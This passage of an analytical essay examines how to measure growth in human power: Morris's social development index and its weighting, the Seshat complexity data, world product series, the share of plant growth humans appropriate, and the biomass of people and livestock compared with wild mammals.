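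His total score for 1800 obscures large gains in war-making and information technology. Between 1 CE and 1800, Europeans adopted gunpowder, printing and ocean-going warships. War-making capacity rose about fourfold and information technology about sevenfold, but together they added only 0.63 of a point to the index, which rose by 17 per cent overall.

A geometric mean would treat a doubling of any trait as equally important. To find it, one multiplies the four growth factors together and takes the fourth root:

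(7.4 × 16.7 × 2,083 × 6,250)^(1/4) ≈ 200.

If the index averaged the traits' doublings, which are 2.9, 4.1, 11.0 and 12.6, it would have grown 200-fold since 1 CE instead of 21-fold, using the same scores.

The growth of the index also depends on the year in which every trait gets equal points, which Morris set at 2000. If he had instead given each trait 250 points in 1800 and scored later societies on that scale, information technology and war-making would dominate the total for 2000, and the index would have grown 347-fold in two centuries instead of 18-fold. The geometric mean gives the same growth whichever year is used.

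| How the four Western scores are combined | Growth factor, 1 CE to 2000 | Growth factor, 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the points set in 2000 (Morris's method) | 21 | 18 |
| Geometric mean | 200 | 83 |
| Sum, with equal points in the starting year | 2,089 | 347 |

The geometric mean is the fairest of these if each trait matters equally, but it depends more on the weakest evidence. If electronic media were 500 times as capable as the media of 1900, rather than 50 times, all the earlier information scores would be a tenth as large. The geometric mean's growth since 1 CE would then rise from 200-fold to about 360-fold. Morris's total for 1900 would fall by less than 2 per cent, largely because his sum gives so little weight to the numbers he is least sure of.

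A geometric mean also cannot measure growth from 10,000 BCE, because three of the four scores were zero then. Morris's sum can, and it grows 166-fold by 2000, but this figure depends on how many traits he chose. In 10,000 BCE the whole score came from energy, which then grew 46-fold. The other three traits rose from zero to a combined 656 points, making the final total 3.6 times the energy score, so the sum grew by a factor of 46 × 3.6 ≈ 166. If Morris had added four more traits that foragers lacked and modern people have, such as metalworking or medicine, the growth factor could have more than doubled, to about 350, for the same history. The 166-fold rise is therefore a poor estimate of how much more powerful people became.

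Morris considered using energy alone. He describes the other three traits as ways of using energy, and admits that all four overlapped heavily for most of history, even though he says traits should be independent. A graph of energy alone looks much like the full index. The West leads for about 90 per cent of the time since the late ice age, the East leads between roughly 550 and 1750 CE, and both regions rise steeply after industrialisation.

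Morris kept traits other than energy capture because of the 20th century. By his figures, the largest city quadrupled in size, war-making capacity rose 50-fold and information technology 80-fold, while energy capture per person little more than doubled. A measure of energy alone would miss most of this change. This is a good argument for counting more than energy, but a weaker one for adding the traits together, since his method hides similar changes in every century before the 20th.

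### Errors, regions and Morris's replies

Morris says his scores are bound to be wrong, and that the useful question is how wrong they are. He tested them by raising all the Western scores by 10 per cent and lowering all the Eastern ones by 10 per cent, then doing the reverse. In his original figures, the West leads for 92.5 per cent of the time since the ice age, and the East leads from 541 to 1773 CE. The East still leads for seven centuries when the changes favour the West, and the West still leads for 56 per cent of the time when they favour the East. He concludes that neither an ancient, permanent Western advantage nor a recent accident can explain the pattern.

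Errors of 20 per cent would overturn this result. Depending on their direction, the West would always have been ahead or the East would have led for about 90 per cent of the time. Morris rules out errors this large because they lead to conclusions he finds absurd, such as Rome in 1 CE scoring only 5 points less than industrial Japan in 1900. He judges that his margin of error is probably below 10 per cent and certainly below 20.

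Currie points out that it is hard to say whether 10 or 20 per cent is a realistic error when some of the values are arbitrary. Uncertainty about the size of ancient Rome could alone produce an error that large. Most historians accept a population of a million, but a minority think it never exceeded 500,000. If the minority are right, the Western total for 1 CE falls by 11 per cent, from 43.30 to 38.62. The West would still be ahead of China, which scores 34.20, but its lead would be about half as large.

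These tests concern which region led, and errors of this size matter much less for growth. If the score for 10,000 BCE were wrong by 20 per cent, the index would have grown between 139-fold and 208-fold. Changing how the traits are combined affects the result much more.

Currie also objects that Morris sometimes set one region's score by comparing it with the other's. For instance, Morris rated the armies of 16th-century Ming China below those of the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. The index therefore partly assumes the difference between regions that it is meant to measure. Currie also notes that Morris places the Western core in western Europe in 1500 and 1600 but takes the largest Western city from outside it, using Cairo for 1500 and Constantinople for 1600. This makes little difference to the total. Even if the largest city in western Europe had been half the size of Cairo, the score for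 1500 would fall by only about 6 per cent.

Currie still thinks Morris's broad conclusions are probably sound. He considers city sizes the most objective of the four sets of data, and on their own they show much the same rise and fall of East and West as the full index. He also reports that Morris repeated the exercise with logarithms of the scores, which reduces the dominance of energy, and found basically the same pattern. Both checks support using the index to rank the two regions, but they cannot show whether people became 20 times or 200 times as capable.

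The historical sociologist Ricardo Duchesne objects to how Morris defines his regions. Because Morris traces the West back to the first farmers of southwest Asia, his definition includes the Islamic world. Duchesne (2011) calls this definition far more arbitrary than the ones it replaces, and argues that Morris reduces the West to a place when it is a culture formed by Greek competitiveness, Roman law and Christianity. His review is polemical, and much of it concerns the merits of European civilisation rather than how to measure development. Morris argues that a geographical definition lets him compare like with like over 16,000 years, while one based on Greece or Christianity could not cover the time before they existed.

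In measuring the growth of human power, following whichever region was ahead matters more than the region's label. The Western score fell by a third between 1 CE and 700, from 43.30 to 28.47. But China had reached 38.91 by 700 and 42.73 by 1200, nearly the Roman level. A series that always follows the leading region falls by only a fifth after Rome, because much of the supposed dark age was a change in which region led.

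Morris also defends his choice of traits. He says that the alternatives he tried had worse evidence or overlapped with each other, and that any plausible set would give much the same result. Some critics say that scoring societies dehumanises them, and he replies that nobody can explain why one region came to dominate without comparing regions. He publishes his sources and reasoning for each score, so critics can replace any they think are wrong. This openness is probably the index's greatest strength, because anyone can recalculate the totals with different weights.

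### The Seshat databank

A single score assumes that societies develop along one line. Currie argues that Morris's one-dimensional index can't test this assumption, because two societies that reached 30 points by quite different routes look identical. He was involved in Seshat, a databank designed partly to answer such questions, which collects information on past societies from many historians and archaeologists. Morris wanted as few traits as possible, but Seshat's designers deliberately included overlapping ones, so that if nobody knows a kingdom's population, for example, its territory and number of administrative levels can still indicate its size.

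Turchin, Currie, Whitehouse and colleagues (2018) used the databank in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity that structures global variation in human social organization*. They chose 30 regions, three from each of ten larger areas of the world, so that the sample included places where complex societies arose early, late or hardly at all. They recorded the societies present in each region at 100-year intervals, for a total of 414 societies over about 10,000 years.

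They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics. Three measure size: the society's population, its territory and the population of its capital. The others are levels of hierarchy, specialised government, public works such as roads and canals, writing and record-keeping, kinds of text, and money. The size measures use a logarithmic scale, which keeps early changes from being almost invisible, as they are in Morris's sum.

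Turchin and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures the most variation between societies. One component captured about 77 per cent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed to it by similar amounts. A single component could capture this much because large societies also tended to have deep hierarchies, officials, records and money, even in parts of the world that had little contact with each other.

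This is better evidence for a single dimension than Morris's index could provide, because the method could have found several. It does not show that the characteristics cause each other, and choosing nine that historians already associate with complex states makes a strong common pattern more likely. The single dimension also leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. Shin, Price, Wolpert and colleagues (2020) examined this remainder in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* and found that societies tended to grow in size first, then to develop writing, money and other ways of handling information, and only then to grow much larger. Two societies with the same complexity score may therefore have quite different strengths.

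The Seshat component also has no natural zero, so it can show how many standard deviations more complex one society was than another, but not how many times more complex. Its nine characteristics don't include energy or weapons, which means it measures how people organized themselves better than what they could do to the world or to each other.

Leaving weapons out of the score made it possible to test whether they drive complexity. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 17 possible causes, alone and in many combinations, predicted later growth in the size, hierarchy and government of societies. Agriculture and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, were the best predictors. If this is right, competition between societies explains much of the growth in organization. The test can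 establish which change tended to come first, but an unmeasured third cause could have produced both.

Seshat's most public dispute concerned missing data. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François, Savage and colleagues (2019) reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing usually appeared after societies had become complex. Beheim, Atkinson, Bulbulia and colleagues (2021) re-examined that analysis in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. For about three-fifths of the data points, nobody knew whether people held such beliefs, and the original analysis had counted the beliefs as absent. Early societies left few written records, so this may have made the beliefs seem to start later than they did. When Beheim and colleagues handled the gaps differently, the conclusion reversed.

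*Nature* retracted the paper in 2021. Whitehouse's team revised the data and analysis and still argued that complexity usually came first. The dispute was about religion, so it does not overturn the 2018 complexity measure, for which researchers filled gaps in the data with many plausible values and checked whether the result changed. But any score for early societies faces the same danger, because evidence is scarcer for earlier periods, and recording every unknown as a zero makes almost everything appear to grow.

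### World product before and after 1800

Economists add up different things people do in another way, by valuing them in money. World product is the value of everything people produce in a year, adjusted for inflation. It does not need Morris's points, because prices supply the weights. A radio counts for more than the energy needed to run it if people will pay more for it.

Researchers estimate early world product by multiplying population by income per person. Good statistics exist only for about the last two centuries, and even then not for every country. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, put average income at roughly $440 a year in 1 CE and $670 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Because income per person rose by only about half in his estimates, most of the growth in his world product before 1820 comes from population. His series is therefore much less independent of population estimates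 than it appears.

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), J. Bradford De Long tried to infer early incomes from population growth, on the Malthusian assumption that populations grow faster when people are better off. He put world product, in 1990 dollars, at about $18.5 billion in 1 CE, $175 billion in 1800 and $41 trillion in 2000, a 2,200-fold rise since 1 CE. Maddison's figures give only about a 330-fold rise from 1 CE to 1998.

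Much of the gap comes from new goods. No one in 1800 could buy antibiotics or an electric light at any price, and ordinary price indexes largely leave out the benefit when such things first appear. De Long therefore assumed that the usual figures understate growth since 1800 by a factor of four. A correction like this is reasonable, but its size is very uncertain, and it changes the result far more than any dispute about Roman wages.

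*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) uses almost no estimates of early incomes. Kremer reasoned that if extra food leads to extra people, then population is a rough measure of technology before industrialisation. He also assumed that more people produce more inventions, so larger populations should grow faster. For most of history, world population did grow faster as it got larger. He tested the idea further by comparing places that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the densest population and most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

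*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) gives a series for world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts with about 4 million people living on $400 a year, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends above $70 trillion. Population rose about 1,900-fold and income per person about 24-fold, so world product rose around 45,000-fold. The rise in income is more than twice the tenfold rise in average energy capture, as one would expect if people also learned to get more value from each unit of energy. But the starting income is an assumption. If foragers lived on the equivalent of $800 a year at modern prices, income per person rose 12-fold, close to the rise in energy capture.

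Roodman fitted a curve in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. The curve follows the series fairly well, although the economy grew faster after industrialisation than earlier growth would predict, and more slowly in recent decades. The apparent acceleration before 1800 is mostly an acceleration in population, so the fit adds little to what Kremer had already found.

Since 1800, world product has been a better guide than energy to how much people can make and buy. But it values weapons at what they cost, which is odd for a measure of power. A billion dollars of government spending on warheads adds no more to world product than a billion spent on uniforms.

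## The share of plant growth that people take

Unlike world product and energy capture, which have no obvious ceiling, the amount of plant matter the land can grow in a year is limited, and almost every land animal depends on it for food. Ecologists therefore estimate what share people take. Most recent estimates fall between a fifth and a quarter, roughly double the share a century ago. Older estimates range from 3 to 39 per cent because researchers have counted different things.

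Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugars, and burn some of the sugars to stay alive. Net primary production, or NPP, is the plant matter they add each year after meeting their own needs. Animals, fungi and many microbes live on it. Researchers usually measure it in tonnes of carbon, which makes up about half of a plant's dry weight.

Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, distinguish three amounts. Potential NPP is what would grow on a piece of land each year, in today's climate, if nobody used it. Actual NPP is what grows there now, and remaining NPP is the part that stays in the ecosystem after harvest. Human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP, is the gap between the potential and what remains:

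HANPP = potential NPP − remaining NPP.

Because remaining NPP is actual NPP minus the harvest, this is the same as

HANPP = harvest + (potential NPP − actual NPP).

The part in brackets is the growth lost through land use. A forest may keep its leaves for most of the year, for example, while a field of wheat is green for only a few months. Harvest here also includes the straw farmers leave on the field, the roots that die when they cut a crop, the grass livestock eat and the vegetation that burns in fires people set.

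Suppose a hectare of land would grow 6 tonnes of carbon a year as forest. A farmer clears it and plants a crop, and later buys fertiliser and better seed.

| Tonnes of carbon per year on one hectare | Poor yields | Better yields |
|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP | 6 | 6 |
| Actual NPP | 4 | 6 |
| Harvest | 3 | 4.5 |
| Remaining NPP | 1 | 1.5 |
| Growth lost through land use | 2 | 0 |
| HANPP | 5 | 4.5 |
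| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 83% | 75% |

The farmer harvests 50% more, but human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) falls because the crop now grows as much as the forest did and more plant growth remains after the harvest.

Crops can outgrow the vegetation they replace. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an average hectare of the world's cropland in 2020 would have grown about 5.5 tonnes of carbon without people, but grew 6.05. People harvested 4.3 tonnes and left 1.75. Subtracting what they left from the potential 5.5 tonnes shows that they appropriated 3.75 tonnes, or 68 per cent of the potential. Crops in Asia, helped by irrigation and fertiliser, grew 43 per cent more than natural vegetation would have, while crops in Africa grew 28 per cent less.

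### Why estimates run from 3 to 39 per cent

In 1973 the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens calculated that the food, feed and timber people used directly came to about 3 per cent of plant growth on land. In 1986 Peter Vitousek and colleagues published three estimates. Their low estimate counted only what people and livestock consumed, and was also 3 per cent. Their intermediate estimate, 27 per cent, added everything else that grew on cropland and tree plantations, whether or not anyone harvested it, and the plants that people destroyed by clearing land and setting fires. Their high estimate, 39 per cent, also included growth lost where people had degraded land or turned it into desert. Writers rounded the high estimate to 40 per cent and used it to argue that the world economy could not grow much further.

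Stuart Rojstaczer and colleagues used the intermediate definition again in 2001 and estimated the uncertainty. Their estimate was 32 per cent, with a range from 10 to 55. In 2004 Marc Imhoff and colleagues worked backwards from what each nation consumed, using multipliers to add waste such as the branches that loggers leave in the forest, and got 20 per cent. Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, used the definition set out above, potential minus remaining growth.

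| Estimate | What it counts | Date of the data | Share of potential NPP on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittaker and Likens | Direct use | 1950s | 3% |
| Vitousek and colleagues, low | Direct use | 1970s | 3% |
| Vitousek and colleagues, intermediate | Everything that grows on cropland and plantations, plus clearing and fires | 1970s | 27% |
| Vitousek and colleagues, high | The same, plus growth lost through land conversion | 1970s | 39% |
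| Rojstaczer and colleagues | As Vitousek's intermediate estimate | 1980s–1990s | 32% (10–55%) |
| Imhoff and colleagues | Consumption, with waste in production | 1995 | 20% (14–26%) |
| Haberl and colleagues | Potential minus remaining growth | 2000 | 24% |

In their 2014 review, Haberl and colleagues argue that differences in definition explain most of this spread. When their team recalculated all three of Vitousek's estimates using much more detailed data for the year 2000, the results were close to the originals. They think Rojstaczer's range is so wide because he relied on global averages and did not use detailed maps that already existed. Their argument is a good reason to doubt the extremes of 10 and 55 per cent, though they are defending their own indicator.

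The data remain uncertain because researchers have to simulate how much would grow on farmland without farmers. Matej and colleagues report that most vegetation models put the world's potential NPP at around 60 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but one gives 78 billion. An appropriation of 15 billion tonnes would be 25 per cent of the first figure and 19 per cent of the second. The true gap is smaller, because a higher potential also implies that farming has reduced growth by more, which raises the appropriation.

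People eat very little of HANPP directly. According to the review's breakdown for 2000, harvest made up 60 per cent of HANPP, people used two-thirds of that harvest, and they ate 14 per cent of the used part as plant food. They therefore ate less than 6 per cent of HANPP, or 1.3 per cent of the land's potential growth. Livestock ate about four times as much.

### A doubling since 1910

In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (2013), Krausmann, Erb and colleagues applied one definition of HANPP to the whole period from 1910 to 2005. They found that it rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and from 13 to 25 per cent of potential plant growth. When they varied their assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, the rise in tonnes stayed between 99 and 129 per cent, so the doubling is more certain than the absolute amounts.

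Population grew nearly fourfold over the same years and economic output more than seventeenfold. Output doubled about 4.1 times, population 1.9 times and HANPP 1.1 times. HANPP per person fell from 3.9 tonnes of carbon a year to 2.3, and almost all of the fall came after 1950.

The harvest grew almost exactly in step with population, even though each person ate more food and more of it came from animals. This richer diet was possible because coal, oil and gas replaced firewood, and tractors replaced working animals. In Austria before 1950, growing feed for those animals took 15 to 20 per cent of all farmland.

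Higher yields account for the rest. In the early 20th century, HANPP was 2.1 tonnes for each tonne of carbon people harvested, because farmland produced much less plant growth than the vegetation it had replaced. By 2005 it was only 1.6 tonnes. The growth lost on an average hectare of cropland halved, from 2.35 to 1.17 tonnes of carbon a year. Farmers nearly doubled their cropland, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, yet the total growth lost on it was slightly lower in 2005 than in 1910. They raised yields with fuel, fertiliser and irrigation, often damaging soil and wildlife.

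### Recent estimates and proposed limits

For 2020, Matej and colleagues put HANPP at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19 per cent of potential growth. Much of the difference from Krausmann's 25 per cent for 2005 probably comes from method. Matej and colleagues appear to leave out fires that people set, which made up about 12 per cent of HANPP in 2000. Removing a similar share from Krausmann's figure for 2005 would lower it to about 13 billion tonnes, or 22 per cent. Matej and colleagues also used the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat, whereas earlier studies used the higher. They report that their totals agree with those of a study by some of the same researchers that ended in 2010, which would be odd if the share had fallen only recently.

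Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity*, found that HANPP continued to rise between 2004 and 2017, reaching 14.9 billion tonnes in 2017. That is about 23 per cent of the potential plant growth implied by their other figures. But the gap they report between HANPP and a proposed limit implies a share nearer 30 per cent, so their results are not quite consistent.

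Research on planetary boundaries sets limits on human pressure, beyond which the risk of destabilising the Earth's living systems is thought to rise. The best-known recent work, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* by Katherine Richardson and colleagues (2023), sets the limit for the share of plant growth that people take at 10 per cent. This is a judgement about how much people can safely take, so it does not conflict with estimates of how much they do take.

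Richardson and colleagues also use a different base, the average NPP of the Holocene before industry. Plants grew less then because the air held less carbon dioxide. In the vegetation model behind Krausmann's series, potential growth rises by about 15 per cent between 1910 and 2005 as carbon dioxide accumulates and the climate changes. The 14.8 billion tonnes that people took in 2005 are 25 per cent of that year's potential, but about 28 per cent of the potential in 1910. The same harvest is therefore a larger share when measured against pre-industrial growth.

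Other researchers have proposed much looser limits. Wang and colleagues used one of 47 per cent, which the ecologist Steven Running reached by excluding growth that people cannot or should not harvest, such as roots, nature reserves and remote wilderness. Another team proposed 33 per cent. People now take about half of what Running's limit allows, but they had already exceeded Richardson's limit in 1910.

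### Before 1900

Much less is known about earlier centuries. The longest national studies cover only growth above ground, so their shares cannot be compared with the world figures, but the shares are high from the start. People in the United Kingdom took between 60 and 70 per cent from 1800 to 2000, with no clear trend. Austrians took about 60 per cent in 1830 and about 50 per cent in 1995. Both were crowded farming countries where people had cleared most of the good land long before.

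For most of the Holocene, researchers have to reconstruct land use from very little evidence. HYDE, the database that also supplies early population figures, combines census data on cropland and pasture with population density. Where no census exists, researchers have to estimate the population and assume how much land each person used. Errors in both carry over into any estimate of HANPP, which also requires a guess at yields.

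The share of plant growth that people took in the year 1 can be estimated only roughly. The world then had between 170 and 400 million people. In Krausmann's regional figures, appropriation per person ranges from 1.3 tonnes of carbon a year in Asia in 2005 to 5.8 tonnes in Africa in 1910. If people in the year 1 were within this range, and potential growth was about the same as in 1910, they took between 0.4 and 4.4 per cent of it. The share would then have risen between 6-fold and 60-fold by 2005. The upper part of the range for the year 1 is more likely, because thinly populated countries tend to appropriate more per person and ancient yields were low. The early farmers of 5000 BCE numbered at most 20 million and would have taken about 0.2 per cent even at the highest rate per person.

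The share taken by foragers is harder still to estimate because they set fires. If five million foragers each used 5,000 kilocalories of plant matter a day as food and fuel, they used about a million tonnes of carbon a year, or some 0.002 per cent of what the land could grow. The share would have grown more than 10,000-fold since then. But foragers also burned grass and scrub to drive game or encourage fresh growth, and a few people can burn a very large area. If, purely for illustration, their fires consumed a tenth as much vegetation as the fires people set in 2000, their share would have been about 0.35 per cent, and it would have grown only about 70-fold since then.

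It is unclear how to count such fires, because lightning would have burned some of the same land, and people who burn a little every year can prevent larger natural fires. Haberl and colleagues call the accounting "conceptually intricate". Any growth factor for HANPP since the ice age therefore depends mostly on an assumption about fire and is unreliable.

### What the share can tell us about power

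People already take a quarter of the land's plant growth, so HANPP, which is a share, can at most quadruple. If Running is right about how much people can harvest, it cannot even double. An observer in Britain in 1800 would have found even less room for it to rise. This ceiling mattered little while the share was tiny, but it now makes HANPP a poor guide to further growth in power. One remedy is to divide what people take by what they leave. That ratio has no upper limit, and it rose 2.2-fold, from 0.15 in 1910 to 0.33 in 2005.

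HANPP can fall as people become more capable, a more basic problem that the ratio does not solve. Austria's share fell by a sixth while its population doubled and its harvest grew by about 70 per cent. Britain's harvest doubled with no clear change in its share. Farmers who irrigate a desert have surely gained power over nature, yet HANPP there can be negative, because the crops leave more plant matter behind than the desert would have produced.

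HANPP can also fall because a society has weakened. In the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, it dropped from 22 to 16 per cent of potential growth after communist rule and its farming system collapsed. Someone who saw only the percentages could not tell this collapse from Austria's success. Increases are just as ambiguous, since overgrazing that ruins a pasture raises HANPP but benefits nobody. One study that Haberl and colleagues cite finds that dryland degradation eliminates about 2 per cent of the world's annual plant growth.

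HANPP also leaves out fossil fuels, so it can fall even when people use as much energy as before, or more. This happens when a household switches from firewood to coal. The reverse is also possible. Krausmann and colleagues expect HANPP to reach 27 to 29 per cent by 2050 if past trends continue, but it could reach 44 per cent if people also grew another 250 exajoules of plant fuel a year. If that fuel only replaced coal and oil, people would have no more energy than before, but their power as measured by HANPP would have risen by about half.

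Nearly all HANPP research also leaves out the sea, where plankton and other marine plants account for roughly half of the world's photosynthesis. Fishing fleets can therefore remove all the large fish from a stretch of ocean without changing the HANPP figure.

A country's result depends on whether researchers count the plants that grow within its borders or those needed for what its inhabitants consume. Wang and colleagues found that Japan's consumption in 2017 required more than five times as much HANPP as took place on Japanese land, while Brazil's required a third less than took place in Brazil. The consumption measure is closer to economic power because it reflects how much plant growth people can command abroad. Even so, the highest figures per person were in Paraguay, Uruguay and Mongolia, which have few people and a lot of grazing land, though none is considered a great power.

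### What is left for other species

Vitousek and colleagues wanted to know what human use of plant growth implied for other species, which, they wrote, "must use the leftovers", rather than how capable people are. Some of the features that make HANPP a poor measure of absolute power make it useful for comparing people with other species. A deer cannot eat grass that a cow has already eaten, and it loses the same food whether a farmer harvests the plants or destroys them by mistake. Energy capture does not measure this competition, because people who burn more coal do not take it from any animal.

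The link to extinction is plausible but not firmly established. According to the species–energy hypothesis, places with more available food support more species, so removing food should reduce their number. In 1990 the ecologist David Wright estimated HANPP at 20 to 30 per cent and found this consistent with estimates at the time of how many species were lost or in danger. Other ecologists objected that the number of species often peaks at moderate levels of plant growth. A 1999 review of field studies found this pattern about as common as one in which the number of species rises with plant growth. But a 2012 review concluded that earlier authors had misclassified many cases and that the number of species generally rises with plant growth.

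The few studies that compare places by how much plant growth remains after harvest find more species where more remains. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would need maps of the species each place has lost, and Haberl and colleagues could find none with enough detail.

The kind of growth that remains matters as well as the amount. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* points out that fields and plantations are monocultures. Stubble in a maize field and leaf litter in an old forest may contain the same amount of carbon, but they feed very different numbers of species. HANPP counts them as equal, so it probably understates how much people have taken from other species as farming has intensified.

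This measure may also understate human power over other species. The trees in a national park count as growth that people have left alone, although a government could open the park to loggers next year. Remaining NPP measures the plant growth that other species have now, but in most places people could take that too.

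## The weight of people and livestock against wild mammals

Ecologists can compare groups of living things by their total weight, or biomass. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while all the wild mammals on land and at sea weigh roughly 60 million. In the 1850s the two groups weighed about the same. At the start of the Holocene, people weighed well under 1 per cent as much as the wild mammals on land.

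Comparing animals by total weight accounts for differences in body size. Bats make up about two-thirds of wild land mammals by number, but the roughly 1,200 bat species together weigh only about as much as the three elephant species.

### How researchers weigh mammals

To find the biomass of a species, researchers multiply the number of animals by their average weight. Human biomass is easy to estimate this way. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) multiplies the 2021 population of 7.95 billion by 50 kilograms, an average that includes children, and gets 398 million tonnes. Governments also report how many cattle, pigs and sheep farmers keep. The biomass of wild mammals is much harder to estimate because nobody has counted most of them.

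Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, found worldwide counts for 392 land species, about 6 per cent of the total. They assumed that four animals in ten are young and weigh half as much as adults, so the average animal weighs 80 per cent as much as an adult. Together, the 392 species weighed about 12 million tonnes. For another 4,413 species, the team used a statistical model to predict the number of animals per square kilometre from each species' body weight, place in the food chain, range, risk of extinction and broader taxonomic group. They multiplied this density by the area of the species' range and its average weight, which added 10 million tonnes. The total was 22 million tonnes, with a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 38 million.

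The model's estimate for a single species is typically off by a factor of about five and a half, or about ten for the simpler version used for mammals under a kilogram. Errors in both directions partly cancel when thousands of species are added together, and the counted species make up more than half the total weight. But adding species together doesn't cancel the error if most of the counts are too low.

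The ecologist Luca Santini and colleagues argued that the total was a gross underestimate. They multiplied local measurements of density by the size of each species' range, and got 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that ecologists mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities are too high to apply to the whole range. By Santini's method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia 20 to 1, and there would be ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts count. Ten large, closely monitored species supplied about 85 per cent of Santini's 55 million tonnes, so the reply explains most of the difference. It is less convincing for small mammals because, as Clark (2023) points out in *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, nobody monitors most species over most of the planet.

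Marine mammals have better records, with worldwide counts for 72 of 121 species. Greenspoon and Krieger's team estimates that they weigh 39 million tonnes in total, with a range of 20 to 80 million, and baleen whales make up about three-fifths of that. All wild mammals, on land and at sea, therefore weigh about 61 million tonnes. Adding the low ends of the land and marine ranges gives 33 million, and adding the high ends gives 118 million. Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes and people about 390 million. Dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes, nearly as much as all wild land mammals combined.

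These are live weights. About two-thirds of a mammal is water, and carbon makes up half of the rest, so dividing live weight by six gives its weight in carbon. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, used carbon to compare mammals with trees, fungi and bacteria. They knew of only two earlier attempts to weigh all life, by Whittaker and Likens in the 1970s and by Vaclav Smil in a book for general readers. The 2018 estimates were 60 million tonnes of carbon in people, 100 million in livestock and 7 million in wild mammals, or live weights of about 360, 600 and 42 million tonnes. The Milo Lab, which produced both this census and the 2023 one, put the uncertainty in the 2018 figure for wild land mammals at about fourfold, a much wider range than in the 2023 census.

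### The fall since 1850

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals together, and says that wild biomass has since fallen by more than half. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a Weizmann Institute press release about the same research, says it has fallen by about 70 per cent, to 60 million tonnes. The two statements are compatible. A drop from 200 million tonnes to the 2023 estimate of 61 million is 70 per cent, but given the range around that estimate, the drop could be anywhere from 41 to 84 per cent, even if the 1850s figure is exactly right.

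Marine mammals account for most of the weight that wild mammals have lost. According to the press release, their total weight fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million today because of industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-20th century. They have recovered a little since 1986, when a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect.

The land figures for 1850 are less reliable. Our World in Data puts wild land mammals at 50 million tonnes, while subtracting the release's marine figure from the total leaves 70 million. According to the release, African elephants in 1850 weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now. Elephants would then make up roughly a third of the 1850 land total, so an error in their estimate would change it substantially.

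Many other species have no historical records. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the researchers assumed the biomass of such land species had stayed constant since 1850. If these species also declined, the 1850 total was higher than estimated and the fall since then was steeper. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* makes the same assumption about 47 marine mammals, and its researchers expect their method to underestimate past numbers more often than overestimate them.

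People and domesticated mammals went from weighing about as much as wild mammals to weighing 18 times as much, or between 9 and 33 times given the present uncertainty. The weight of people and domesticated mammals grew about 5.5-fold, which raised the ratio by 2.5 doublings. The fall in wild mammal biomass added another 1.7 doublings.

### Back to the ice age

Our World in Data extends the series with palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky's estimates for land mammals. Its figures appear below in millions of tonnes of live weight, along with the 2023 estimate for wild mammals today. The human figure for 10,000 years ago assumes five million people weighing 50 kilograms each.

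| Date | People and domesticated mammals | Wild land mammals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | Close to 0 | 120 | Close to 0 |
| 10,000 years ago | 0.25 | 90 | 0.003 |
| 1850 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Today | 1,100 | 22 | 50 |

The ratio of human and livestock biomass to wild mammal biomass rose about 18,000-fold over the last 10,000 years, or 14 doublings. This is close to the 16,000-fold rise in total energy capture, but the similarity is weak confirmation because population growth accounts for 10.6 doublings in both. Livestock add about 1.5 doublings to the biomass ratio, and the loss of wild mammals adds 2. The estimate assumes a starting population of five million foragers. With 10 million the rise would be 9,000-fold, and with 1 million it would be 90,000-fold.

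The wild baseline is disputed too. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, think that large plant-eaters were several times more abundant at the end of the ice age than Barnosky supposed. They found densities of about 10 tonnes per square kilometre in places as different as the Serengeti, the North American prairie before 1800 and the ancient Siberian steppe. Applying that density to 62 million square kilometres of suitable land, and a tenth of it to most of the rest, gives about 700 million tonnes. They also cite a study of methane trapped in ancient ice. Grazing animals belch methane, and the study's results imply a total of about 800 million tonnes.

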